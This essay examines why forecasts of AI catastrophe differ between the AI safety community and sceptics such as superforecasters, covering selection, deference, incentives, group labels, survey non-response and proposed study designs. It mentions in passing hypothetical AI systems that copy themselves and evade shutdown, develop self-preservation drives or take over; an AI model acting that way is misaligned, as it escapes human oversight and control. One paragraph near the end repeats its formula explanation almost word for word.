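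Some evidence may also never have reached the other side. One concerned participant thought that clever combinations of existing methods could produce superintelligence, but was "not comfortable with speculating in much more detail" on a relatively public forum. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the sceptics unable to judge the claim. They can reasonably raise their forecasts a little because an informed person believes it, but by less than if they had seen the argument. Staff at AI companies who have worked with unreleased models may also have evidence they can't share.

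Stubbornness isn't unique to this subject either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* looked at what scientists reported after working with their opponents on experiments. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists usually had new data, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had one another's opinions. Half of the AI forecasters still moved at least slightly towards the other side, so they don't look unusually closed-minded compared with the scientists.

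So a failure to converge doesn't by itself show that anyone is irrational, but at least one side must be badly wrong, since 0.12% and 20% can't both be good estimates of the same risk. A forecaster who ignores their own cruxes would be better evidence of irrationality. Most of the questions from 2023 resolve in 2030, when researchers can compare how forecasters changed their estimates with how they said they would. If evaluators have found no AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown, Yael should be near 19%, unless other news has changed her estimate. If they have found one, a sceptic who promised to go to 1% and is still at 0.1% will need to explain why.

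## How belonging to a group could change a forecast

The group identity effect is the part of a forecast that comes from belonging to a group rather than from evidence or argument. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, people gave a lot of weight to their own peers' views, but the study couldn't show whether they did so out of trust or loyalty. A group's forecasts can also be lopsided when no member has changed a forecast to fit in, for instance because of who joined. These mechanisms produce different evidence, so researchers can test for them separately.

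### Who joins and who leaves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations become uniform because they attract, hire and keep people who already resemble one another. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI risk, and afterwards 100 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 20% while the other 900 put it at 1%. If 30% of the worried people and 1% of the rest take jobs in AI safety, the field gains 30 worried people and nine unworried ones. The median estimate is then 20% among the recruits and 1% among everyone who heard the case. If selection alone explains the difference, most recruits should have had high estimates before they joined, and joining should not change their estimates.

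A group's average forecast can also change because people leave. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that unhappy members of an organisation can complain or quit, and that those who quit are no longer there to complain. If five colleagues have estimates of 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60% and the two with the lowest estimates leave, the mean rises from 21% to 33% and the median from 10% to 30%. Yudkowsky himself described this process in 2007 and called it evaporative cooling. Comparing one year's survey with the next would suggest that the group had grown more alarmed, but tracking each person would show that nobody had changed their estimate. In the same way, a computer science department becomes less worried on average when its most worried members leave for AI safety charities.

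### Which arguments and opinions people hear

People who at first find AI risk absurd will rarely spend years working out why. The arguments in circulation may therefore be a biased sample, like the scientific literature when researchers don't publish negative results, a problem the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described in 1979. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and each one for concern should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, while each one against should divide them by 1.5. All 20 together cancel out. But if full-time researchers have found eight of the arguments for concern and part-time critics have found only two of those against, a fair-minded reader who starts at 1% will end up at about 10%. If this is happening, paying capable sceptics to work on the question full-time should turn up good new objections.

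Deference can make a few opinions look like many. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how people who sensibly copy one another can all be wrong together. Imagine people deciding one after another whether AI is dangerous. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier people decided but not their hints. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a person goes with their own hint. As soon as one answer is two votes ahead, everybody afterwards should ignore their own hint and copy the majority. The chance that this majority is right is

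0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

A thousand people who decide in this way are about as reliable as five who vote independently. Members of such a group should give similar numbers but struggle to give separate reasons for them, and many should change their numbers together when a leading figure does.

Discussion among people who already agree can also make their views more extreme. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had groups of French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they mostly liked, and Americans, whom they mostly didn't. Both attitudes became stronger. One explanation is that members hear new arguments mainly for the side they already favour, and another is that they like to hold the group's approved view slightly more strongly than the other members do. After a discussion, a worried group might raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to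 30%, and a sceptical group might lower its estimate from 1% to 0.3%. Unlike selection, discussion changes individual people's estimates.

### What people gain by agreeing

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in 1993 why firms end up with yes-men. When a boss can judge work only by comparing it with their own opinion, employees have a reason to report what they think the boss believes. This problem is acute for grant-makers in AI safety, because they won't find out soon whose forecast of catastrophe was right. If jobs and status distort forecasts, people's estimates should move towards those of their funders, and move back once they no longer need the money.

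People can also have an emotional stake in a forecast. The forum writer violet hour points out that good news about AI can hurt, because it may suggest to people that their projects were less worthwhile, or their community less effective, than they had thought. The writer adds that this doesn't show that pessimists reason worse than other people.

Disagreeing with a group can be hard even when no job depends on it. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often if one other person gave the right answer. With AI risk, nobody can see the right answer, which could make it easier to go along with the group. If members are hiding their views, signed forecasts should differ from anonymous ones, and others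 should soon join the first person who dissents publicly.

Finally, people may exaggerate because they expect their listeners to discount what they say. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that listeners can't take a message at face value when the speaker wants something different from what they want. Suppose a listener moves only part of the way towards a stated forecast:

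new estimate = old estimate + w × (stated forecast − old estimate)

Ines believes the risk is 20%. Her listener starts at 1% and gives her figure a weight w of one quarter. If she says 20%, the listener moves to about 6%. To bring the listener to 20%, she would have to say 77%, or 96% if the listener grew suspicious and cut the weight to a fifth. A sceptic facing a worried audience has the opposite incentive, to say that the risk is zero. An employee of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, described being such a listener. The employee found worried experts persuasive but marked their numbers down, ended up near 5%, and could see that this might reward more extreme claims. One could reasonably ask for evidence that anyone inflates their numbers for this reason. The obvious place to look is for people who give higher figures in public than in bets or confidential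 surveys.

### The case against the AI safety community

Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, thinks several of these mechanisms inflate the community's forecasts. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he explains why he distrusts estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was about 10%, which most superforecasters would find alarming.

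Sempere's main complaint is about the selection of arguments. He argues that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing reasons to worry, and that no community has put as much effort into producing reasons not to. A fellow forecaster in his group compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so the defenders sincerely feel they have answered every objection. A newcomer with doubts about AI risk likewise meets people who have prepared for those doubts, and loses the argument whether or not the doubts were sound. This can happen even if everyone is honest, and Sempere suggests the fault may lie with the group as a whole.

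The rest of his case is mostly testimony. Sempere felt pressure from his friends to accept that a well-known rebuttal had refuted Carlsmith's step-by-step method, but he wanted to give the rebuttal only some weight. He noticed that people often became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he suspects that isolating people from their normal lives makes them easier to persuade of anything, true or false. He also quotes a co-founder who had left the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, and who accused it of using those workshops to make people afraid of AI. These are the recollections of people who disliked what they saw. Moving to the Bay Area also brings people closer to those who know most about AI, which could also explain their increased worry. Sempere acknowledges such limits, describing the essay as largely a reaction to a worldview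 he met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still holds.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collects testimony more systematically, from interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Eight called the field too insular. Four thought its members deferred too much, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. The researcher Richard Ngo described the yes-man problem when he said that the field favours people who are worried about AI in handing out jobs and grants. The counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. All 17 also took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews can't show how the field treats people who don't.

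Stories about individual careers are harder to interpret. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo reports that an alignment organisation withdrew a job offer because of vague concerns about him. He had shown it a document criticising attempts to automate alignment research. His account gives only one side, so it doesn't establish that the organisation punished dissent, and he expects that someone there would describe the decision as an effort to keep the workplace comfortable. Nothing in the account shows that his forecasts were the problem.

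In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the community's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities have turned several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community", which shares values as well as ways of producing knowledge. If so, forecasting helps hold the community together, and its members' forecasts are probably less independent than they look. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's remarks about heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the risk of a monoculture. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims.

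Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, how the study began. She said that in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field, and some professors accepted grants without asking about the ideas behind them. She also said that forum users had advised one another not to mention links with effective altruism. The notes to a later podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarise her view that the community sustains itself through a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

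The study explains how a belief could spread and survive, but true beliefs also spread through forums and prizes. It also doesn't estimate how much anyone's forecast has changed. Ahmed has a position in the dispute, too. She told Hendrix that speculative risks take up time that policymakers could spend on problems with testable solutions. Her paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors found contributors by asking around for unpublished work on power in AI. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers, which suggests that critics of a close-knit network can form one too.

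*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It also reports that researchers in the Bay Area often have close friends and partners at the AI companies or in neighbouring offices. One researcher who was hiring said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. These conditions make deference and the selection of members more likely, but the reporting doesn't show how large their effects are. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so the field's biggest donor funds at least some criticism of the field.

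### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, who replied to Sempere, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field. Bensinger agrees that there is social pressure in the community but thinks there is more pressure in the opposite direction everywhere else. The idea that AI will kill everyone sounds like science fiction, so people who voice it outside the community risk looking like cranks. Machine-learning researchers, who far outnumber people working on existential risk, have professional reasons to call their own work safe. Even within effective altruism, he thought in 2023, the most comfortable view was a middling one, with a probability high enough to take seriously but lower than MIRI's. If so, social pressure should push estimates toward the middle and lower the most pessimistic ones.

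Bensinger also thinks that a lopsided search for arguments matters a good deal when people are looking for the tenth argument but much less when they are looking for the thousandth, because by then anyone can find the main points on both sides and weigh them. However, he concedes that the search for arguments against AI risk has been shallower and has mostly produced points that win casual conversations or fill popular articles. This concession supports much of Sempere's case, since a thousand shallow objections may still not include the best one. Sempere replied that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI and that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to answer him.

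The two men's claims about social pressure can both be true, because people feel pressure from those whose approval they need. Someone whose employer, flatmates and friends all work on AI safety has little to fear from the general public's opinion. A professor whose promotion depends on colleagues who find the subject embarrassing has little reason to worry about what people on an AI safety forum think.

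The community's open disagreements are better evidence that it tolerates dissent. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah said in 2019 that there was a 90% chance that AI would be safe without any special intervention. In a public review of Carlsmith's report, requested by Open Philanthropy, Ben Garfinkel gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 0.4%, less than a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. Bensinger published a list of reasons for optimism in 2018, and he also posted a conversation in which someone called his account of another person's views "a ridiculous straw man". The interviewer in *Big Picture AI Safety* found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven interviewees accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

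Dissent therefore can't be ruinous, at least for established members. But one of Sempere's fellow forecasters noted that Shah and Garfinkel, who count as sceptics within the community, still think AI is a very big deal. The community may accept a wide range of estimates yet include nobody who puts the risk as low as one in a million.

Silence from a group is weaker evidence of intolerance than it seems to the person being ignored, who will feel they have met dogmatism whether or not their argument was good. A newcomer to the Effective Altruism Forum complained that users had downvoted a post on unsafe AI without offering any criticism, and took this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome. Someone replied that every intellectual community has assumptions it starts from, dissent it values and claims it ignores. Biologists, for example, don't argue for evolution again whenever a creationist writes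 to them. It would be more useful to know how much disagreement the community treats as valued dissent. One could test this by posting the same sceptical argument under the names of a respected member and an unknown one, or by having neutral experts grade the posts that nobody answered.

Some people have also given warnings at their own expense, as Coxon did by leaving Anthropic before his equity vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. According to Bensinger, the investor Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's first big donor, stopped supporting it because it had become too gloomy. MIRI had started out trying to build advanced AI quickly, and its founder had to abandon that plan when he became worried.

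When someone sacrifices a lot to give a warning, that is good evidence that they mean it but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people have given up their savings for prophecies that failed. The sacrifice can also be smaller than it looks if the person gains admirers or job offers in another group.

### The same pressures on other groups

Superforecasters built their reputations largely on respect for base rates. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 why investment managers who care about their reputations copy one another. A mistake hurts a manager's reputation less when everyone else made it too. A superforecaster who gave extinction a 20% chance would stand out among colleagues who gave it 0.4%, and might not be proved right in their lifetime. If concern for reputation keeps superforecasters' estimates low, the forecasts they sign should be closer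 together than the ones they give anonymously.

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, in which Carlsmith published the superforecasters' 1% beside his own 5%, also gives their answers for each of his six premises. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three, which cover whether people will build powerful AI and how hard it is to align, and lower probabilities to the last three, including 5% instead of 40% for humanity losing power. A general reflex against hype should have lowered all six. These answers would fit better with a habit of accepting new technology but doubting forecasts of disaster, or with an honest judgement that people would react in time.

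A financial stake could lead staff at AI companies to forecast either a lower or a higher risk of catastrophe. Talk of danger may frighten customers and regulators, or it may advertise how powerful the product is. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Another passage in the same article contains the opposite accusation, that AI companies talk up catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to prevent it. Since a financial motive could explain either a low or a high forecast, the number alone can't show whether that motive affected it. Testing for an effect requires looking for changes, such as whether people revise their forecasts after they leave the company or sell their shares.

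Academics had reason to avoid the subject. Until recently most of them considered worries about existential risk "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra now calls safety research a very hot topic, and applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. If fear of embarrassment used to hold academics' estimates down, the estimates should have risen as the subject became respectable. But a rise wouldn't prove much, because AI also became far more capable in the same years.

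Academics who criticise the AI industry for other reasons also report pressure. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue that included Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found several of the papers too negative about the computing community. His co-editor Jenna Burrell said that people use the word "optimism" to shut down conversation. Neither worries about extinction the way MIRI does, so a person can be under pressure from technology optimists and still have a low p(doom).

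Sempere's point that nobody pays for scepticism also needs qualifying. There may be no institute devoted to scepticism, but people who build or invest in AI have plenty of reasons to argue that AI is safe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote one of the more thorough attacks on the case for doom, run an AI company. If the worried camp's salaries count against its arguments, these three writers' salaries should count against theirs. Someone known as an optimist may also find an alarming discovery as unwelcome as a worried researcher finds a reassuring one.

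### Doomers and optimists

People who are pessimistic about AI rarely call themselves doomers. Their critics use the word more often, and it resembles "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss their elders. Some members of the community want to drop it for that reason, and because it describes a kind of person rather than an estimate. They cite the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who wrote that people can't have a fruitful argument about something that has become part of their identity. If the evidence changes, someone who identifies as a doomer can't lower their estimate from 30% to 10% without also leaving the group.

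The word is also vague. One opponent of the label assumed it meant someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 80%, but heard several other definitions after asking around at a party. "AI pessimist" has been suggested as a politer substitute, but it could mean either someone who thinks disaster is likely or someone who is gloomy by temperament. Many people who think disaster is fairly likely work cheerfully to prevent it.

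The same dispute arose over the opposite label when the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who think extinction from AI is unlikely, called their position "AI optimism". Critics said they were building an identity around a conclusion. One of these critics still thought the existing community was plainly pessimistic, and that this description could be true even if people refused to treat pessimism as an identity. Others denied that the community was pessimistic, citing Shah's estimate of a 90% chance of safety and Christiano's estimate of a 10% to 20% total risk.

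Some evidence suggests that labels alone can create loyalty. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told schoolboys that they had been grouped by their taste in paintings, but the groups were actually random. The boys gave more money to members of their own group, even though they didn't know who those members were and gained nothing by helping them. But sharing out money is different from estimating a probability, and the camps in the AI debate existed before anyone named them. A survey could test the effect cheaply by asking respondents whether they are optimists or pessimists, with a random half asked before they give their forecasts and the other half after. In the meantime, calling people "people who say 10% or more" is clumsier than calling them "doomers", but it makes it easier for them to change their minds.

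### A motive is not a refutation

If a critic proves that worried researchers have a motive to exaggerate, their warnings become weaker evidence that the risk is high, but the motive is not evidence that the risk is low. C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and going straight to explaining why they believe what they do.

A simple model shows how much a motive should matter. Say an unbiased expert would call the risk high 80% of the time if it really is high, and 20% of the time if it is low. Hearing "high" from that expert multiplies the odds by 4. Now suppose that a share b of the experts in a group would say "high" whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio becomes

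(b + 0.8(1 − b)) / (b + 0.2(1 − b))

| Share who would say "high" regardless | Likelihood ratio | An observer who started at 50% moves to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| one half | 1.5 | 60% |
| everyone | 1 | 50% |

Even if the group's members would say "high" regardless, the ratio only falls to 1, so the observer should ignore the group and return to 50%, not go below it. The same reasoning applies to a sceptical group whose members would say "low" regardless.

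In this model, a forecast that goes against the group's bias is as informative as it would be if nobody were biased. Only unbiased members of the worried group say "low", so hearing "low" from one of them divides the odds by 4 however common the bias is. That is a reason to pay particular attention to a low estimate from an alignment researcher, or a high one from a superforecaster or an investor in AI. But one has to choose whom to listen to before seeing the answers, because a few of several hundred researchers will always disagree with the rest, and anyone who wants to quote a dissenter can find one.

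## Testing for a group effect in the data

AI safety researchers give higher forecasts of catastrophe than most other people do, but that difference isn't a measure of group identity. Suppose the members of some group give an average of 20% and outsiders give 2%. The gap of 18 points has three parts:

gap = difference before joining + effect of what members learned + group identity effect

If the members already averaged 14% before they joined, selection accounts for 12 of the 18 points. The other 6 arose after they joined, and some may come from reading good arguments or working with new models. The same calculation applies to superforecasters, whose group could be lowering their forecasts. Any part can also be negative, so two groups with identical forecasts could still both have a group effect.

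### Designs that would tell them apart

The most useful missing data are forecasts people made before joining the field. A training programme such as MATS could ask every applicant for a probability of catastrophe, promise that nobody who makes admissions decisions will see it, and ask again a year later. Changes in the rejected applicants' forecasts would show how much opinions shift without the programme. Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison between them fair, because only chance would decide who got in. Researchers would also have to follow people who leave the field.

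Such a study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × s² / d²

people, where s is the standard deviation of their forecasts. AI researchers' answers to the main extinction question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points, so detecting a 5-point effect would take about 330 people per group. If people's first and second forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces this to about 120.

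A lottery removes selection effects but doesn't separate the effects of learning and loyalty. To do that, the programme could give everyone the same reading and tutors, and have half of them study at home and half in a shared office. Colleagues also pass on information, so the researchers should then show the home group any arguments that came up only in the office. If the home group's forecasts still haven't moved as far as the office group's, loyalty becomes a more likely explanation.

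Cheaper experiments could compare signed with anonymous forecasts, remind only some respondents of their group, or randomly assign worried people to like-minded or mixed discussion groups. The reminder must not include evidence about the risk, because "most alignment researchers say 20%" gives people a reason to change their minds as well as appealing to their loyalty. Each experiment should also include sceptics.

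### An audience before and after a talk

The nearest thing to a before-and-after study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both polls, and their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

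Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, relative to the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down. Good arguments and a wish to agree with the speaker would both produce a rise, so the ratio doesn't distinguish between them. There was also no control group. A second audience that heard a sceptic would show how much people move towards the speaker's view, whatever it is.

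Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't. If learning the arguments generally made people more worried, the better-informed would probably have given higher estimates. But newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so selection could have hidden such a difference.

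### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

In a broader sample, people who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. About two-thirds were academics. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the study. Respondents rated how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

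Field describes two clusters of opinion. In one, AI is a controllable tool without goals of its own, and people overstate the risk of catastrophe. In the other, advanced AI is an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters are groups of statements whose answers are correlated. They don't show that respondents fall into two camps, because the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly from unworried to very worried.

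The terms included instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

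Field suggests that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and they learn its vocabulary as they read. People who can define "succussion", the shaking that is supposed to strengthen a homeopathic remedy, probably believe in homeopathy more often than people who can't, but few doctors would take this as a reason for doubters to read more about it. Knowing what "genetic drift" means probably also correlates with accepting evolution, and in that case the knowledge is a reason for the belief. The correlation alone doesn't show which kind of case this is. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily attribute their concern to ignorance.

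A few safety researchers may account for much of the link between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated. The average answers that Field gives for safety researchers are all whole sevenths, which suggests that there were only seven of them. They disagreed so strongly with the statement that being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.4 with agreeing with it. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, these seven would produce a correlation of −0.2 between that knowledge and agreement, even if the knowledge made no difference among everyone else. Repeating the calculation without them would be an easy way to check this.

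The survey also contained a small experiment on learning. Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked about the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had any effect. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, so a comparison of two texts could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The result counts against the idea that five minutes of reading makes sceptics worried, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of reading.

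Grace and colleagues found a similar link in their much larger survey. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about them. They too warn that the link could result from learning or selection.

### Who answers surveys

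Selection can also distort a survey when worried people are more willing to fill it in. Response rates in this field are low:

| Survey | Whom the researchers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | everyone they could contact who had published at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field | mostly authors at one AI conference, plus students, personal contacts and safety fellows | 111 | about 10% |
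| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) | authors at leading machine-learning conferences | 582 | 6.2% |
| O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?* | AI researchers chosen by the team | over 4,000 | 4%, according to AI Impacts |

A low response rate is harmless if opinions have nothing to do with who responds. Suppose a share s of respondents are worried, and worried people are k times as likely to respond as others. The true share of worried people is then

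s / (s + k(1 − s))

In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If these worried researchers were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond as others (k > 0.578/0.422), their share of all researchers would be below half, and the well-known median of 5% would be too high. But even if they were twice as likely to respond, 41% of all researchers would still give such an outcome at least a 5% chance.

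Grace and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing public information about 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, had guessed that senior people would be less likely to respond, telling Scientific American that such surveys favour those without "tons of e-mail". These differences are large, but most of the characteristics were only weakly linked to people's views on AI, so they probably didn't change the results much. The comparison can't detect whether people ignored the survey because of their opinions, since the opinions of those who didn't respond are unknown.

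The invitation gave sceptics little to object to, since it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Thomas Dietterich did. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share at 5% or above would drop from 57.8% to 49%, putting the median just below 5%. This is a worst case, because many probably left before reaching the first mention of extinction. AI Impacts adds that people who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that activists don't produce the headline figure, though it is weaker evidence about sceptics who never opened the survey.

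The obvious remedy is to ask the people who didn't respond. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the researchers picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to say when human-level AI would arrive. The three who replied didn't expect it later than the other respondents had, but three people are too few to support a conclusion, and the question wasn't about danger. Grace has suggested paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently, which would be a far better test.

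Even a perfect response rate wouldn't correct for an unrepresentative invitation list. Mitchell complained that the 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where many researchers think the focus on extinction distracts from present harms.

Each camp can cite a survey that seems to support its view. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when O'Donovan's team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. This doesn't contradict a median forecast of 5%, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. In the 2023 survey, more people expressed serious concern about false information than about any other listed danger. The people who run surveys may also have loyalties.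 Critics point to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists, while Karanam describes the language of existential risk as growing out of a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology".

### What experiments on politics can add

Political psychologists have tested group loyalty more directly. In the best-known experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of results and asked them to interpret it. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The recovery rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), although the raw counts make the cream look good. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People were more likely to read the gun table correctly when the answer suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among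 those who were bad with numbers and 45 points among those who were good with them.

Kahan calls this identity-protective reasoning. People use their intelligence to defend what their group believes, because an ordinary person loses nothing by being wrong about gun control but may lose a lot by disagreeing with friends. If AI forecasters reason this way, greater expertise would make the two camps disagree more.

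The claim about numeracy has a mixed record. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant found the same pattern in Australia in 2020, using data about climate change. Emil Persson and colleagues didn't find it in a preregistered replication in 2021, nor did Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand in 2023, with a large probability sample of Americans. The simpler finding that people interpret evidence more accurately when it fits their views has held up more often. But Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook point out that members of rival parties also start with different beliefs about the facts. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans work should be suspicious of data suggesting they don't, whatever their friends think. Likewise, an alignment researcher who picks holes in a reassuring experiment may be loyal to a group, or may just find the result surprising.

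I therefore take this work as a reason to think that experts may be biased, but not to predict that the cleverest will be the most biased. The gun table had a right answer that anyone could calculate, whereas a forecast of extinction leaves more room for loyalty to a group to affect the answer. But most AI forecasters work on the subject professionally and have more reason than Kahan's respondents to care about getting it right.

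Some partisan answers aren't sincere beliefs. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. Researchers can't pay people for a correct answer about extinction, but they could run the same experiment with forecasts of AI accident counts that will be known within a year. If payment brought the forecasts of worried and sceptical people closer together, some of their disagreement would have been insincere.

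Exchanging views with like-minded people can widen or narrow such gaps. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups in liberal Boulder and in conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Afterwards, even in anonymous answers, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. In 2019, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola let like-minded partisans see one another's numerical estimates on factual questions and paid them for accuracy. Both parties became more accurate and moved closer together, because the people who were furthest off tended to change their answers most.

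A forecast of extinction is a number, as in the second experiment, but nobody can be paid for getting it right. People also argue about it for years, as in real politics. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a rough idea of which experiment is more relevant. Participants spent one stage in teams of their own type, yet opinions hardly changed over the tournament, so a few weeks among like-minded colleagues probably didn't have a large effect. But the participants were strangers writing online, and there was no control group of people who kept forecasting alone.

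Forecasting itself might weaken group loyalty. In 2019 Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported that people who took part in forecasting tournaments ended up with more moderate political opinions than comparison groups did, and also saw their opponents as more moderate. Putting numbers on beliefs and then seeing the results seems to make people humbler. This may carry over to questions about AI that resolve soon, but probably less well to extinction, where the results never come. It also isn't clear what a moderate forecast of extinction would be, because the middle of a probability scale isn't a moderate position in the way the middle of a liberal-to-conservative scale is. A sceptic who moved from 0.1% towards 50% would not normally be described as becoming more moderate.

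### Twenty forecasters who count as two

If members of a group share their mistakes, adding more of them improves the average very little. Call the difference between a forecast and the true probability its error. If each of n forecasters' errors has a variance of σ², and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors of n forecasters each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so the crowd's average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. The same formula applies to disasters that share a cause. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

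| Forecasters | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

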